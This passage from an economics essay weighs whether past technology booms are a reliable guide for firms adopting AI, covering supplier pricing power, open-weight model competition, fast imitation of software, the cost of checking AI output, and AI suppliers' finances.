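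If Kshirsagar is right, firms that expect cheap AI after a crash, as the precedents suggest, are too optimistic. Testing this requires knowing what three-year-old chips rent for when new ones stand idle, which nobody can observe until demand falls short of supply. Data-centre buildings and power connections should keep their value for longer than the chips.

### A supplier with power over its customers

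Kshirsagar also thinks AI suppliers can take more of their customers' gains than railways could. American regulators eventually limited what railways charged, and the rates depended on weight and distance, so a farmer who grew a more valuable crop kept the difference. Railways could not easily see which farms were profitable, and they knew little about farming. AI suppliers face no such limits on their rates, can see from their customers' requests which products are succeeding, and sell competing products themselves.

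Electricity companies also charged by use, so the comparison depends on how high the rate can go. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models an economy that buys AI from a single foreign supplier. In most cases the supplier raises its price until firms would do just as well without AI.

For the ten-person firm, the tool cuts the labour cost of a job from $800 to $400, so the most a supplier could charge is $400 a job. The table assumes that every firm pays the same fee, sets its price a quarter above its costs, as in the earlier example, and sells 100 jobs a month with five staff:

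| Supplier's fee per job | Price of a job | Customers save a month | Firm's profit | Supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| $100 | $625 | $37,500 | $12,500 | $10,000 |
| $400 | $1,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

A fee of $100 a job is the same as the $2,000 per worker that wiped out the firm's profit in the earlier example, where the price stayed at $500. Here every rival pays the fee too, so the price rises to cover it, and the supplier's revenue comes out of the customers' savings. Firms in a competitive industry would have lost the saving to customers anyway. A powerful supplier does more harm to a firm that would have kept the saving, such as one with a patent or a trusted brand.

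In the model, workers who lose their jobs push wages down, which makes the old method cheaper and lowers the most a supplier can charge. If wages fell by 10 per cent, a job would cost $720 without the tool and $360 with it, and the highest possible fee would drop to $360. The supplier can charge for access as well as for use. Access fees reduce the number of firms the industry can support, and if a government caps only one of the two charges, the other will rise.

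A supplier that competes with its customers can also give them worse service. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company that could slow its rivals' responses or withhold features. Suppose the company earns $40 a month from each user of its own coding tool and $10 from each user of a rival tool that runs on its model. If slowing the rival down wins over 100 users, the company gains $3,000 a month. But if the rival responds by moving its remaining users to a different supplier, the company loses $10 a month for each of them, and it ends up worse off if there are more than 300.

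Besanson considers the risk at Anthropic higher in coding tools, where Claude Code competes with products that use Anthropic's models. This judgement rests on assumed values and was not meant as an estimate. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, recalls that in April Anthropic stopped heavy users of other companies' AI agents from running them on its flat-rate subscriptions. The decision fits the model, but a company would also make it if those users cost more than they paid.

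### Open-weight models as a limit on prices

Kshirsagar identifies the main objection to this argument. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. If these open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones, suppliers of closed models can't charge a premium much larger than the difference in quality is worth.

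Open-weight models are months behind the best closed models, but estimates of the gap vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before each open-weight release a closed model had reached the same score. The best open-weight model in December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. For an earlier period, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The shorter estimates may therefore understate the gap.

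Prices have responded to competition from open models, which Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, says can set the price without winning the market. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 per cent. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that at the old price Luna would have compared badly with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Ornn calculates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model does a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed one costs, though closed models are cheaper at some levels of quality. *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*, in The Information, reports that business customers at a conference credited both open models and price cuts with restraining their bills.

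Several things weaken the limit on prices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output in August, and that closed models keep a clear lead in expert office work. Most of the popular open models are Chinese, and Raschka finds that the best American one was 177 days behind, so a ban on Chinese models would roughly double the lag. In the economic model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a firm also has a reason to stay with one supplier, because it learns to adapt that supplier's AI model more cheaply over time. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) adds that rival suppliers would compete their profits away if switching were easy, but that a shortage of computing capacity can lock clients in.

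Anthropic's accounts show both its pricing power and what it spends to keep it. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Customers paid almost seven times the computing cost of serving them. But Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing to develop new models, without which open-weight models would catch up. Its operating margin in the second quarter was 8 per cent, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026).

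So far, the suppliers have pricing power but spend most of the proceeds to stay ahead. If they start keeping more of the proceeds, the precedents will prove too hopeful, especially for firms that have some protection from competition themselves. One sign would be a closed model that keeps its price after an open-weight model matches it. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* gives mixed evidence, since Anthropic has taken a hard line on discounts for customers who use up the tokens they bought, while OpenAI has been more flexible.

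### Copies within weeks

The open-weight models are also a case of fast imitation, which may be happening to ordinary software too. 404 Media reported in October 2026 that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of video games, work that had taken volunteer teams years. Mostly functional AI-written copies of Microsoft Office and Adobe products had also appeared, though their legal status is unclear.

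At Nordhaus's decay rate of 20 per cent a year, an innovator's share halves in about three and a half years. A new feature that at first brings in extra profit at a rate of $100,000 a year would earn $500,000 in total, before discounting. If faster copying halved the extra profit every two months, the total would be about $24,000, and a firm that spent $50,000 on the feature would lose about half its money.

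But AI also makes the feature cheaper to build. If the cost falls from $50,000 to $5,000, the firm still makes money despite the fast copying, though much less than before. Innovation becomes unprofitable only if copying time shrinks much faster than the cost of inventing.

Copying a program is also easier than copying a business. Mozilla's survey of developers found that open models reach production use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Poor performance was named as a challenge by 17 per cent of developers, computing costs by 27 per cent and maintenance by 24 per cent. A copied office program has the same disadvantage, because a company that switches to it needs someone to maintain it, move the files and take responsibility for security.

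Faster imitation would have changed little for mills and farms, since their rivals could already buy the same looms and seed. The precedents are too optimistic a guide mainly for firms that plan to escape price competition by launching new software. For other firms, cheap copies reduce software costs, but their competitors save too. The effect of imitation should show up in what software companies can charge when contracts are renewed. Salesforce and Microsoft were still raising prices in 2025 and 2026, so imitation had not yet lowered prices for their customers.

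### Whether AI also does the new work

Cotton mills kept hiring in the nineteenth century because every extra yard of cloth still needed a weaver. Athey and Scott Morton assume that AI can remove one type of worker from an industry altogether, so that higher sales don't bring those jobs back. Automating most of a job has nearly the same effect. If a job that took 16 hours now takes eight, sales have to double to keep everyone busy, but if it takes half an hour, sales have to rise 32-fold.

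Firms and workers also adapted to earlier technologies by moving to different work. Bank tellers spent more time selling loans, and travel agents turned to complicated trips. AI can already draft loan advice and plan trips, so new tasks may not last as long as the ones they replace. The remaining tasks may also become crowded. One firm that moves its spare staff into in-person advice may earn enough to cover their wages, but if thousands of firms did the same, the price of that advice would fall. Athey and Scott Morton note that selling abroad offers less relief than it did to earlier industries, because foreign competitors will have AI too.

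People may go on paying for work that a machine could do, because they want someone they can trust or simply prefer a person. Others need physical work done, such as plumbing or nursing. Klarna began hiring people for customer service again, and JPMorgan Chase is opening branches for advice. These cases hint at continuing demand for human workers but don't show how large it is. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that governments could add to it by spending more on teaching and care.

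Even if that demand is large, it may help workers more than it helps their employers. A programmer can retrain as a nurse, but a software company has no particular advantage in running a hospital. Most of the new work would then go to other firms, which is another example of selection.

AI could also create new markets. *How the AI Boom is like the Internet Boom* (2025), a newsletter essay, cites the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey's point that if the nineteenth century had brought only better looms and ploughs, we would have no antibiotics or jet engines. If AI speeds up discovery as well as office work, it will create products that nobody can sell today. In 2025, Frey doubted that AI was being used this way.

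If AI takes over new tasks as quickly as old ones, the precedents are much too optimistic a guide, since even the survivors of the internet era could move to tasks the technology had not taken over. Pay in care work and the skilled trades would help show whether this is happening. If pay and employment there both rose, that would mean demand is strong, but if employment rose while pay fell, it would mean displaced workers are moving in and pushing pay down.

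### The time it takes to check

More recently, in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) has argued that AI will raise productivity less than computers did because people have to check its output. He notes that a spreadsheet may contain bad data but doesn't invent arithmetic, and that a source found through a search engine is the same as the one on the library shelf. AI can make errors that look correct. In April 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing with invented citations, which the opposing lawyers had found.

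Frey calls the work of checking AI output a "verification tax". Suppose a legal memo takes ten hours to write and AI drafts it in minutes. If a lawyer can check the draft in four hours, the firm saves about six. If the lawyer has to reconstruct the reasoning to be sure of it, checking may take eleven hours, longer than writing the memo without AI. This could explain why customer-support agents, whose answers are easy to judge, gained from AI, while experienced programmers in one randomised trial took 19 per cent longer with it. However, the programmers were using tools from early 2025, and much better ones have since replaced them.

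Better models may reduce the work of checking AI output, but they do not remove it. Automatic tests can check a program in seconds, and software can look up whether a citation exists. A person still has to judge whether an argument is sound and take the blame if it isn't. Earlier technologies faced similar obstacles, as the long reorganisation of factories and offices shows. Frey's argument therefore depends on whether the cost of checking falls as fast as the cost of drafting, and he gives no measurements of that.

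A bottleneck that holds back output can protect profit. If every firm like the ten-person one depends on a partner who can approve only 100 jobs a month, none can sell more, so none has a reason to cut its price. Each could use AI for the other work, dismiss five staff and earn $60,000 a month, as much as if it alone had the tool. But rivals would then bid for the partners, who are the scarce input, and much of the gain would go into their pay, as farmers' gains went into rent. Frey also warns that firms that hire fewer beginners will have fewer experts later, which would make such partners even scarcer.

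If Frey is right, the precedents overstate how much AI will raise output and understate how much profit it will bring, at least for firms that own their expertise, such as partnerships. Fees for audits and legal work should then fall less than prices for software, which is easier to test. The 14 per cent cut in the fee for KPMG's own audit is evidence against this, but it is a single contract.

### Speed and money

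Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Lorica, whereas electric motors took decades to spread through American factories. This speed both helps and hurts the firms that buy AI. They may wait less than the eight years that Goldman Sachs found for computers, but their rivals also adopt sooner, and firms gain from AI mainly while they are ahead. The ten-person firm earns an extra $40,000 a month when only it has the tool, so a five-year lead brings in $2.4 million and a six-month lead $240,000.

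The companies building AI data centres are also richer than those that laid fibre. Global Crossing had little income besides its cables, whereas Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon can pay for data centres out of other businesses. The newsletter essay lists their stronger balance sheets as a difference from the dot-com era. For firms that use AI, the precedents therefore overstate the risk that a supplier collapses. They may also overstate the chance of bargains. Bankruptcies helped to make fibre cheap, but a company that can afford to hold on to unused capacity need not sell it at a loss.

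Not every builder has that cushion. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to spending at least $475 billion on future computing, more than 14 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. Its revenue is growing very quickly and the payments are spread over many years. But it owes much of the money whatever happens, while many of its customers can cut their use with little or no notice. Anthropic is trying to move them to multiyear contracts with minimum spending.

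The essay also describes economist Dan Cao's model of the dot-com crash, in which the technology worked but share prices fell because the gains spread to the rest of the economy more slowly than investors had expected. A long delay over checking or reorganisation could do the same to AI companies. The price of AI computing might then collapse, as the price of a link from Los Angeles to New York did, or the large owners might keep it up. Customers would learn from the outcome how much AI's finances differ from those of the internet boom.
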